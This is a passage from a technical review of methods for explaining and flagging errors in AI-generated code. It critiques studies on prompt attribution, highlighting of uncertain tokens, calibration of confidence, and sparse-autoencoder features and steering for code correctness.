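| Other task, Qwen 3B | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
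| Other task, Qwen 7B | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Other task, Qwen 32B | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Other task, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every row. It did significantly better than random scores and TokenSHAP throughout, and better than GPT-5-mini's guesses on the three Qwen models. On GPT-4.1-nano, the guesses had a lower average than FeatureSHAP, but the difference was not significant. Results for summarization were similar. FeatureSHAP averaged 0.017 to 0.049 for nonsense, while random scores averaged 0.173 to 0.194.

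### Why the test is easy to pass

The way Vitale and colleagues selected cases almost guarantees FeatureSHAP a good result. They kept only cases in which the model produced the same output with and without the inserted sentence. Deleting that sentence therefore gives a similarity of 1, the maximum, and no other part can have a lower score.

An invented example shows the calculation. To score a part, TokenSHAP takes the average similarity for the prompts that contain it and subtracts the average for those that lack it. When each prompt drops a single part, only one prompt lacks any given part. The scores always add up to zero, so the method has to adjust them to get positive shares. The table assumes that it subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the new total, which would explain the many scores of exactly 0.

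| Deleted part | Similarity to original program | Score | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the vowels in the text | 0.4 | 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45 | 67% |
| Treat capitals and small letters alike | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 33% |
| Sentence about zebras | 1.0 | 0.55 − 1.0 = −0.45 | 0% |

If FeatureSHAP works this way, it is surprising that its averages were above 0 at all. Perhaps the models sometimes gave different outputs for the same prompt, or deleting any part of some prompts changed nothing, so the method had to share the credit equally. The adjustment would also be a problem for users, because the least influential part would always get 0 per cent, even if it mattered a great deal. If the zebra sentence were removed, the instruction about capitals would drop from 33 per cent to 0, although deleting it would have the same effect as before.

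TokenSHAP has no such guarantee. It deletes one token at a time, which leaves a damaged sentence about zebras in the prompt, and nobody had checked whether the damage changes the output. Vitale and colleagues then added up the scores of all the tokens in the sentence, so small errors could accumulate. The comparison shows that scoring larger parts avoids this kind of error, but not that FeatureSHAP is better at identifying which requirements shaped a program.

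A method can also pass this test without being faithful. If it gives all the credit to one genuine part of the prompt, even the wrong one, the inserted sentence gets none and the method scores perfectly. The inserted text was about as long as a typical part of the prompt, so a rule that always gave all the credit to the longest part would have done very well without running the model. In practice, GPT-5-mini came close to FeatureSHAP without querying the models it was explaining. Vitale and colleagues note that it can spot an inserted sentence because the sentence looks out of place. That is a good reason not to trust its guesses as explanations, but it also means that giving little credit to the inserted sentence is weak evidence of faithfulness.

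The test can detect only one error, giving credit to irrelevant text. It does not show whether a method ranks the relevant parts correctly, and Vitale and colleagues say that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient. They excluded the original parts of the prompt from the evaluation because nobody knows how much credit each deserves.

The prompts Vitale and colleagues kept may also be unusual, because they are the ones for which the model's output was hardest to change. For nonsense sentences in code generation, between 127 and 395 of the 1,140 prompts remained, depending on the model. They removed about 13 per cent for having more than 12 parts. In the rest, inserting nonsense apparently changed the program's text 60 to 87 per cent of the time, although some of the changes may have been trivial.

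Researchers could test the ranking by calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the two or three highest-scoring parts together and comparing the results with those for random parts of similar length. Scores from single deletions could fail this test, because two parts that carry the same information can both score 0 and still matter a great deal together. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to the tools available to an AI agent and includes a broadly similar test. It reports a 13-fold difference in quality between removing important tools and removing unimportant ones.

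### What 37 participants thought of the scores

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network. Of these, 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and only 7 worked in industry, although the researchers describe the participants as practitioners. Each participant saw six outputs from GPT-4.1-nano, three programs and three summaries, with the parts of the input shaded according to their scores. In one example, the model summarized a function that creates a virtual machine. The function's first line received 45.53 per cent of the credit, and a line that stores the name of an operation received 0 per cent.

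To measure faithfulness, the survey asked participants whether they agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important to the model's output. Answers ranged from 1 to 5, and the median was 4 for both programs and summaries, but only 3 for one of the three programs. Vitale and colleagues conclude that participants thought the scores accurately reflected the model's decision process.

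Like the students who rated highlights for Kou and colleagues, the participants could not check what the model had depended on. Their answers therefore measure only agreement with human judgement, that is, whether the highlighting matched their own idea of what should matter. Participants also saw the scores before giving their opinion, which may have influenced it. In the CodeQ survey, people accepted many explanations that they would not have produced themselves.

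Participants also answered three questions about whether the highlighting helped them understand the output, check it against the input, and decide whether to accept, modify or reject it. The median for usefulness was again 4. According to the paper's abstract, FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions, but the survey recorded only participants' opinions about this. Participants did not have to find a fault, and the study did not compare them with people who saw the same outputs without highlighting.

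Some participants raised a risk that such a comparison could measure. One wrote, "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well", while overlooking the rest. Vitale and colleagues reply that they intend the scores to support a developer's reasoning, not to replace it. Another participant wanted links between each part of the prompt and the corresponding code, as did several students in the study by Kou and colleagues.

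### Using the scores to revise a prompt

One participant said that seeing too little emphasis on a regular expression would lead them to write a better prompt. Vitale and colleagues describe a similar use, in which a developer asks for a file-search tool that ignores case, handles large files and sorts results by relevance. FeatureSHAP gives the instruction to ignore case a low score. The developer emphasizes that instruction, regenerates the program and checks whether the instruction's score has risen.

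Because the scores are calculated with CodeBLEU, they depend on how much of the code an instruction changes. Ignoring capitals may take only a call to `.lower()`, so that instruction could get a low score even if the model followed it perfectly. Sorting by relevance may take a dozen lines, and would score higher even if the sorting were wrong. Besides the two meanings that Vitale and colleagues give, a low score can therefore mean that the requirement made a small but essential change. If the score rises after the developer rewrites the prompt, that shows only that the instruction now affects more of the code. Searching for a file name with mixed capitals would show directly whether the program ignores capitals.

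## Marking the parts of generated code that may be wrong

Someone reviewing a finished program usually wants to know which lines of code to check first, but attribution scores point to words in the prompt. The engineers in Sun and colleagues' workshops liked the idea of underlining code that the model was uncertain about, and OpenAI's web interface already had an option to highlight improbable tokens. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such highlighting helps programmers.

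### Two ways of choosing what to highlight

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared three versions of a code completion tool. One showed the code alone. Another highlighted every token to which the code model, OpenAI's Codex, had given a probability below 0.694. The third highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change or delete. To predict these edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. They call this an "edit model", though they did not train a general model. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code, 205 characters for improbable tokens and 203 for likely edits.

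The edit highlights were therefore close to an answer key. The experiment can show how much good highlights help, but not whether software can produce them for a program nobody has corrected yet.

The 30 participants worked for one large US technology company and had some experience of Python. Sixteen had never used an AI completion tool. Each participant corrected three short programs, using a different version of the tool for each, with a limit of ten minutes per program. They could run a set of tests at any time. The tasks came from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews, and Codex had made different kinds of mistake in them:

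- A check on whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 had sensible logic, but Codex had written it largely in the syntax of Ruby, another programming language.
- A conversion to base 7 added a surplus "0" to every result.
- A search for the most common word in a text contained two small errors, one of them a misused function.

### Effects on speed, edits, correctness and preference

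| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | not applicable | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| The same tokens, changed without highlighting | not applicable | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | not applicable | 2.93 | 3.92 |
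| Participants who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Participants finished about a minute sooner with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, a statistically significant difference. They also finished about 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably reduced the measured benefit, since 44 per cent of participants ran out of time with the edit highlights, compared with 70 per cent in each of the other conditions. Participants also added significantly less code with the edit highlights than with none.

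The differences in tests passed were not significant. They mostly reflect who finished in time, because in two of the three tasks everyone who finished early passed every test.

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no significant benefit over showing the code alone. Participants changed those tokens almost as often without the highlighting. Highlighting evidently affects what programmers edit only if it marks code that looks worth changing to them.

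Participants rated even the edit highlights roughly neutral for usefulness. They complained that they could not tell whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite it. Their rankings of the three versions seem to have depended mainly on the quality of the program itself, which varied by task. In interviews, they preferred shading to exact probabilities and wanted only a few highlights, and some suggested marking whole lines or blocks.

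### Why an improbable token need not be wrong

A display that shades improbable tokens can mark correct code and miss bugs. When several continuations would work, they share the total probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to call a variable `total`, `result`, `count` or `value`. Each name has a probability of at most 0.25, so the display will shade whichever one the model writes, although all four would work. A few tokens later, the model may write `<` where the task requires `<=`, because `<` is more common in loops of that kind, and the display will leave this bug unshaded because the model gave `<` a probability of 0.97.

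The highlights in the experiment show the same problem. In the base 7 program, the model assigned low probabilities to correct keywords such as `class`, `if` and `return`, where the code could have continued in several ways. The edit highlights marked only the extra "0".

Models often make confident mistakes in security-related code. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, point out that a model often has little uncertainty about a popular library function that is unsuitable for the purpose. An early mistake can also make later ones look normal. Each token's probability depends on the code already written, so the rest of the program may be very probable because it fits the mistake.

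### Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the code is right. Of all programs with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of scores departs from this ideal. The evaluator groups outputs with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

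ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |share correctᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of outputs in group i and N is the total number. An invented set of 100 programs shows the calculation:

| Programs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 30 (60%) | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 15 (50%) | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 9 (45%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |

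The ECE is 0.27, so confidence differs from the share correct by 27 percentage points on average.

A low ECE can mislead. Of these programs, 54 per cent are correct, so a tool that gave every program a confidence of 0.54 would have an ECE of 0 and be no help to a reviewer. The skill score exposes this:

skill = 1 − B / (r × (1 − r))

B is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for faulty), and r is the share correct. A constant confidence of 0.54 has a skill of 0, and perfect predictions have a skill of 1. If each program in the table is given its group's average confidence, the skill is −0.31, worse than the constant.

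When engineers decide what to check first, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their exact values. AUC measures this order as the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, on completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' own probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52 per cent of completed lines with an average token probability above 0.9 passed the tests, but the overall rate was about a third, so the probabilities did contain some information. Codex was well calibrated at predicting the next token in existing code, which is the task that language models train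 on, but this is different from predicting whether a finished line works.

Rescaling adjusts scores using a curve fitted to past results, so a score of 0.95 might become 0.60. It lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, partly by pushing every score towards the overall success rate, and the skill score often stayed near 0. The curves also did not always transfer between tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted them to line completion and applied them to writing functions, the average ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Rescaling normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot move a highlight from a harmless variable name to a wrong operator.

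### Measurements on newer models

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found that four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters assigned almost the same confidence to programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. The average token probability differed by about 0.01 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. Because a fault might lower the probability of only a few tokens, Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program. For CodeLlama, the average probability of these tokens was 0.70 in passing programs and 0.65 in failing ones, with much overlap. None of the 23 measures of uncertainty they tried had an AUC above 0.70.

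On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks, two of the models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, had higher confidence in the programs that failed than in those that passed. For both models, every program in the top tenth by confidence failed. Each model solved fewer than 9 per cent of the tasks, so the result mainly applies to models given tasks that are far too hard for them.

These figures concern whole programs, but a reviewer needs a location. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, and treated the changed lines as the faulty ones. They then tested several ways of scoring the lines that GPT-4o had written:

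| Basis for a line's score | AUC | Skill after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Comparison with other programs the model wrote for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| The model's own rating of each line | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| A probe of a small second model | 0.76 | 0.19 |

There are therefore better signals of faulty code than token probability, including some inside a network. However, the figures combine easy and hard sets of tasks, so some of the success may come from recognizing hard tasks rather than faulty lines. Gros and Devanbu did not test whether highlights based on these scores help programmers.

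More capable models can be badly overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real projects. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actually correct | AUC |
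|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

When told to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the second agent rated 45 per cent of failed attempts at least 70 per cent likely to be correct, down from 72 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for correct and faulty work, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to improve at this, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

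### Highlights with alternatives and reasons

HiLDe, the completion assistant that Anaya González and colleagues built, highlights uncertain tokens only if an alternative would significantly affect what the program does, for example its security. It does not highlight choices that affect only a name. A second model assesses what each alternative would change. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives, with a short explanation of how each one differs.

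Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Participants' code contained an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. They also took longer to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds compared with 36.

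This is good evidence that the whole tool helps in similar tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of highlighting. The alternatives probably contributed a lot. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. That assistant suggested only one method of hashing (scrambling) passwords, whereas HiLDe offered stronger ones.

### In what sense a warning is an explanation

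Showing which tokens had low probability did not help, even though those probabilities are a fact about how the model produced the code. The edit highlights contained no information about the model, and would have been just as good if a person had written the programs. They show where a program fails to do its task, but not why the model made the mistake. That may be enough for a reviewer who can repair the code, but someone who wants to improve the prompt or retrain the model also needs to know the cause.

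Usefulness is easier to test for these markings than for most explanations, because researchers can choose programs with known faults. They can then measure how many faults people find, how long they take, and how much correct code they change unnecessarily. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured most of this, but they judged whether edits were correct only by running tests on the final program.

A warning can be easier to check when it comes with a reason, even if the reason does not explain the model's mistake. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent estimated that a one-line repair had an 85 per cent chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it estimated 25 per cent and pointed out that another function would still leave the new field out of its output. The repair failed, and a developer could have checked the objection by opening that function.

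### Faults that nobody marked

Highlighting some of the code may also change how people treat the rest. One participant in the 2023 experiment said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted", and several others took unmarked code to be correct. This is especially risky when code is missing, because a tool cannot highlight a line that does not exist. Gros and Devanbu handle omissions in their data by marking the token just after the gap, and a display could do the same.

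The base 7 program had such an omission. Deleting the surplus "0" made it pass every test, but it still handled one special case wrongly. Three of the nine participants with edit highlights submitted it in that state, as did three of the ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show an effect.

Edit highlights do not seem to have made participants neglect the unmarked tokens. Participants with highlights left 87.1 per cent of the unmarked tokens unchanged, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants without highlights also left about 87 per cent of those same tokens unchanged. Participants without highlights left a smaller share of all tokens unchanged, 79.3 per cent, because that figure includes the tokens that needed more changes.

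Code review provides stronger evidence. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) had 29 developers review 12 small programs containing 48 planted faults, from duplicated code to errors in logic. Some reviews began with comments from ChatGPT, which identified 42 per cent of the planted faults on average. Developers found a median of 50 per cent both with these comments and without help. If they had kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings and found half of the remaining faults, they would have reached about 71 per cent. The remaining faults may have been harder to find, but developers who started from ChatGPT's comments also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 in total compared with 484 without help.

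Like highlights, the written comments in that study directed reviewers' attention to particular places in the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing automated comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. Delaying highlights in the same way could also work, but reviewers would lose any time the highlights might have saved them in the first reading.

HiLDe's results may include a case of the same problem. Participants often chose a suggested function that blocked one way of reaching files outside a permitted folder, but none used the function that would also have blocked access through symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. One person using the ordinary assistant did fix the whole problem, after reading the documentation. A direct test would leave some known faults unmarked and compare how often people find them with and without highlights elsewhere in the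 code.

### TokenScope

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is an open-source tool for inspecting code as a model writes it. It colours tokens by their probability. For each token, it also shows how uncertain the model was, which other tokens it might have generated and how much attention weight later tokens gave to that token. Users can replace a token and have the model continue from there to see how the choice affects the rest of the program. The tool needs access to token probabilities and attention weights, which many commercial models do not provide, and its analysis of code structure currently works only for Python.

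TokenScope can also summarize these measures by expression, statement, line or block, which are the kind of larger units some participants wanted in 2023. But averaging can hide a doubtful token. For example, a line with nine tokens at 0.98 and one at 0.30 averages 0.91.

According to Esmaeili and Fard, the tool helps practitioners see where confidence drops, identify fragile parts of the code and trace how one token affects the program. They demonstrate it on a short sorting function written by Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters, but did not test these benefits with users. The coloured display uses the same token probabilities that did not help programmers in the 2023 experiment. Replacing tokens seems more promising because HiLDe's users benefited from seeing alternatives, but HiLDe also selected the important choices and explained them.

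## Finding signals of incorrect code inside the network

The numbers a network computes on the way to a token's probability may contain signs of incorrect code that the probability itself does not show. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such signs in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They then altered the network to test whether the signs they found affected the code it wrote.

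### From activations to features

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each position in this list is a neuron. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, which makes it hard to label.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It has an encoder, which produces the long list a from the activations x, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from a:

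a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Training sets the values of W and b. JumpReLU replaces any entry below a learned threshold with zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and the decoder holds a direction for it, which is the pattern that the feature adds to the activations. Training minimizes two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. This penalty discourages the autoencoder from spreading one common pattern over many entries, so a feature tends to respond to fewer kinds of input than a neuron does. A person can label a feature by looking at those inputs, or at the output tokens that its direction makes more likely, but the loss does not ensure that a feature matches a human concept.

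Tahimic and Cheng used ready-made autoencoders from a public collection called GemmaScope, with eight times as many features as there are activations.

### Selecting the features

The tasks came from MBPP. Each prompt contained a description, three test cases and the comment "# Solution:". The model wrote one program per task. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9 per cent did. The study used half the tasks to select features, 10 per cent to set thresholds and strengths, and the remaining 40 per cent to measure the results.

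Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A feature at that point can only reflect something about the prompt that makes failure more likely, such as a difficult task, rather than a bug in the code. Developers could use it to identify risky requests, but not to find a faulty line. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) examines the same position with a simple probe.

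To find features that predict errors, Tahimic and Cheng computed a t-statistic for each one:

t = (mean for incorrect − mean for correct) / √(σ²ᵢ/nᵢ + σ²c/nc)

The means and variances (σ²) are calculated only from cases where the feature was active, and n is the number of programs of each kind. A high t means the feature is reliably stronger before incorrect programs. Reversing the subtraction finds features that predict correct programs.

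For steering, which means pushing the activations along a feature's direction, they wanted features that were active for correct programs and inactive for incorrect ones, or the reverse. They gave each feature a separation score, the share of correct programs for which it was active minus the share of incorrect ones, or the reverse. The best score for correct code was 0.22, far below the maximum of 1. A feature that was active for 40 per cent of correct programs and 18 per cent of incorrect ones would get the same score.

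### An alarm that almost always sounds

Tahimic and Cheng report that the error feature predicts incorrect code reliably, with an F1 of 0.821, while the feature for correct code reaches only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness.

F1 depends heavily on how common each outcome is. About 70 per cent of the programs were wrong, so a rule that calls every program wrong has an F1 of about 0.82. The last column of the table gives the F1 of this rule for comparison, calculated from the overall pass rate.

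| Feature predicts | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 from always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Correct code | 0.828 | 0.362 | 0.504 | 0.46 |

The error feature does no better than always giving the same answer. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98.5 per cent of the incorrect ones. AUC, which does not depend on how common errors are, was about 0.6 for both features. This suggests that both signals are weak, with no real difference between them.

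The same problem affects two other results. When the model chose its tokens more randomly, the F1 for errors rose to 0.986, but more programs presumably failed, which would also raise the F1 from calling every program wrong. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which passed 38.4 per cent of tasks, the F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.76 from calling every program wrong.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

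If a feature matters to a model's output, changing the feature should change the output as the explanation predicts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the usual standard of faithfulness in research on how networks work internally. The test is similar to removing words from a prompt, but it changes values inside the network instead.

Tahimic and Cheng intervened in two ways. Steering adds a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the activations, x + αd. Weight orthogonalization does the opposite, permanently changing the network so that it can no longer write anything along d:

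W_new = W − W dᵀd

For comparison, they also removed a control direction that had no relation to correctness.

| Intervention | Incorrect programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Add the "correct" direction | 4.04% | 14.66% |
| Remove the "correct" direction | not reported | 83.6% |
| Remove the "incorrect" direction | 2.2% | not reported |
| Remove the control direction | 5.5% | 19.0% |

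Steering towards "correct" did more harm than good. At these rates, it would fix about 28 programs in 1,000 tasks and break about 44. Tahimic and Cheng found the corrections statistically significant, and some were real repairs. For example, one function had returned zero for every character, and after steering it counted them. But removing an irrelevant direction also fixed 5.5 per cent of incorrect programs. Steering and removal are different interventions, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but small correction rates can evidently come from disturbing the network almost anywhere.

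They suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a fault. At the reported threshold, the feature flags nearly every program, so selective steering would leave very few correct programs unsteered. A stricter threshold would leave more of them unsteered, but because the feature's AUC is 0.6, it would also miss many errors.

Removing the "correct" direction broke 83.6 per cent of correct programs, over four times as many as removing the control. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. However, the altered model wrote comments or nothing at all, which is good evidence that the direction helps the model write code of any kind. If the direction were specific to correctness, removing it should leave the model writing plausible programs that contain mistakes.

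The "incorrect" direction failed both tests. Removing it fixed fewer programs than removing the control, and steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that their separation score did not find a useful feature for incorrect code.

They did not intervene on the features that predict errors. A difficult task could both activate such a feature and cause the model to fail, even if the feature did not contribute to the failure. Steering with a different feature cannot rule this out.

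### Test cases and descriptions

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changed attention weights at the last token of the prompt. Steering towards "correct" raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it by 12.69. The share on the problem description fell in both cases, by less than 8 points. They conclude that success depends on attending to test cases more than to the description, and recommend that prompts prioritize test examples.

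The measurements compare a steered model with an unsteered one, at one layer and one token, rather than successful programs with failed ones. The steering that raised attention to the tests lowered the number of correct programs overall. The other steering condition produced strings of 8s, so its attention weights are of little use for understanding ordinary mistakes. The advice may still be good, since test cases show the function's name, the form of its inputs and examples of the right answer. A developer can check it without looking inside a model, by shortening the description or removing the tests and comparing how many programs pass.

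### When a successful intervention misleads

Steering can push a feature to values it never reaches in normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this problem in features published by Ferrando and colleagues, whose method Tahimic and Cheng had adapted. One feature was active when a question was about an unfamiliar person, film, song or city. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions Gemma declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent, which seems to show that the model uses it to decide whether it knows the answer.

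Che and Li then set the feature at a single token to a high value that it does reach naturally. This raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the value reached in the published steering raised the share by 12 points.

They also proposed a stricter test. Take two matched inputs, c₁, which shows the behaviour, and c₀, which does not. Copy the feature's value from c₁ into c₀, and measure how much of the natural difference in behaviour Y comes with it:

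installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

Here z₁ and z₀ are the feature's natural values on the two inputs. Copying the value in the opposite direction tests removal. Installing the unfamiliarity feature's value reproduced 12 per cent of the difference and removing it eliminated 7 per cent, but neither result was distinguishable from zero. A set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects scored about 95 per cent on both tests, so the tests can be passed.

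For code, one could swap the feature's value between two wordings of the same task, one that leads to a correct program and one that does not. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that corrected the most programs and did not report how it compared with the feature's natural range. Their results therefore show that steering along the direction can change a program, but not whether the model normally relies on that direction.

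An intervention can mislead even when it uses natural values. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives an example with three numbers. Input A has activations (2, 0, 1) and input B has (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the first number has no effect. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The intervention appears completely successful, but it worked through the second number, while A's output came from the third.

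An intervention that has little effect can also mislead, because a network, like a prompt, can hold the same information in several places. Che and Li found a direction for unfamiliarity in a Llama model. Installing it reproduced 89 per cent of the behaviour, but removing it eliminated only 7 per cent.

### Whether sparse autoencoders are worth using

Many feature labels are based on weak evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a description may predict when a feature is active but fit unrelated features equally well. In some settings, networks with random weights have scored about as well as trained ones on measures of interpretability. Tahimic and Cheng based their descriptions mainly on the ten output tokens that each direction promoted most. The tokens for the error feature included several forms of "None", which might suggest missing values, but also words in other languages.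 They explain the poor precision of the "correct" feature by saying that it responds to well-formatted code even when the code is wrong. But they read this feature before there was any code, which makes their explanation hard to accept.

Researchers can test a feature's label more strictly by using it to predict the feature's activity on new text, including text that almost fits the label and is chosen to expose a wrong one. A label that passes is a real finding about the feature, whether or not the label explains the model's output.

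The other objection is that simpler methods often do as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, where a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5 and one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

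The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find patterns nobody thought to look for, and that researchers can reuse the same features for many questions. This argument is weaker when researchers already know what they want to detect, and in that case Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe trained on labelled examples. Whether a program passes its tests is a known target with plentiful labels, but Tahimic and Cheng did not compare their features with such a probe.

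### A direction from pairs of programs

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, derived a correctness direction from a model's activations without an autoencoder. They gave the model pairs of finished programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and subtracted one program's activations from the other's. They chose the direction along which these differences varied most, and scored each new program by how far its activations lay along it.

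They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on choosing the correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, using the direction identified the correct program 50 to 56 per cent of the time. Asking the models for their confidence did so 25 to 41 per cent of the time, and choosing the program with the highest token probabilities only 5 to 6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected by chance.

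That last figure suggests a problem with the test. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three incorrect ones came from language models. The models evidently assigned the reference solutions low probability, so a direction that detects whether a language model wrote a program could score well without detecting faults.

A second experiment avoids this by having each model rank ten of its own programs for each task. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct on BigCodeBench.

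| Model | Random choice | Direction fitted on BigCodeBench | Direction fitted on synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

The direction that had done very well in the four-way choice now did worse than random choice for every model. With 367 tasks, each difference amounts to only a few programs, but its large advantage had disappeared. Results on HumanEval were mixed. For Qwen, the top-ranked program was correct 85.1 per cent of the time, against 64.5 per cent for random choice, but for OpenCoder the direction fitted on HumanEval did worse than random choice. Ribeiro and Devanbu say they do not know whether the signal reflects an understanding of the code's logic or superficial patterns that go with correct code.

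A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), compared 576 configurations of models, data and methods and found no single best one. Averaging the activations over the whole program and subtracting the class means raised accuracy in the four-way choice on BigCodeBench to between 71 and 77 per cent. The same method scored only 36 to 41 per cent for three of the models when the directions were fitted on a different collection of tasks.

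They also made pairs that differed only in the fault, such as by changing `a == b` to `a != b`. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on these pairs distinguished correct from faulty code in new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but did not help choose among the benchmark's original candidates. Success on the original test may depend on something besides detecting faults, though artificial faults may also differ from the ones that models make.

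Neither study intervened on the direction or involved developers. Both validated it only by checking whether its scores matched test results, so their findings concern how well the direction predicts faulty code and don't explain why a model wrote it.

### Clusters of similar tokens

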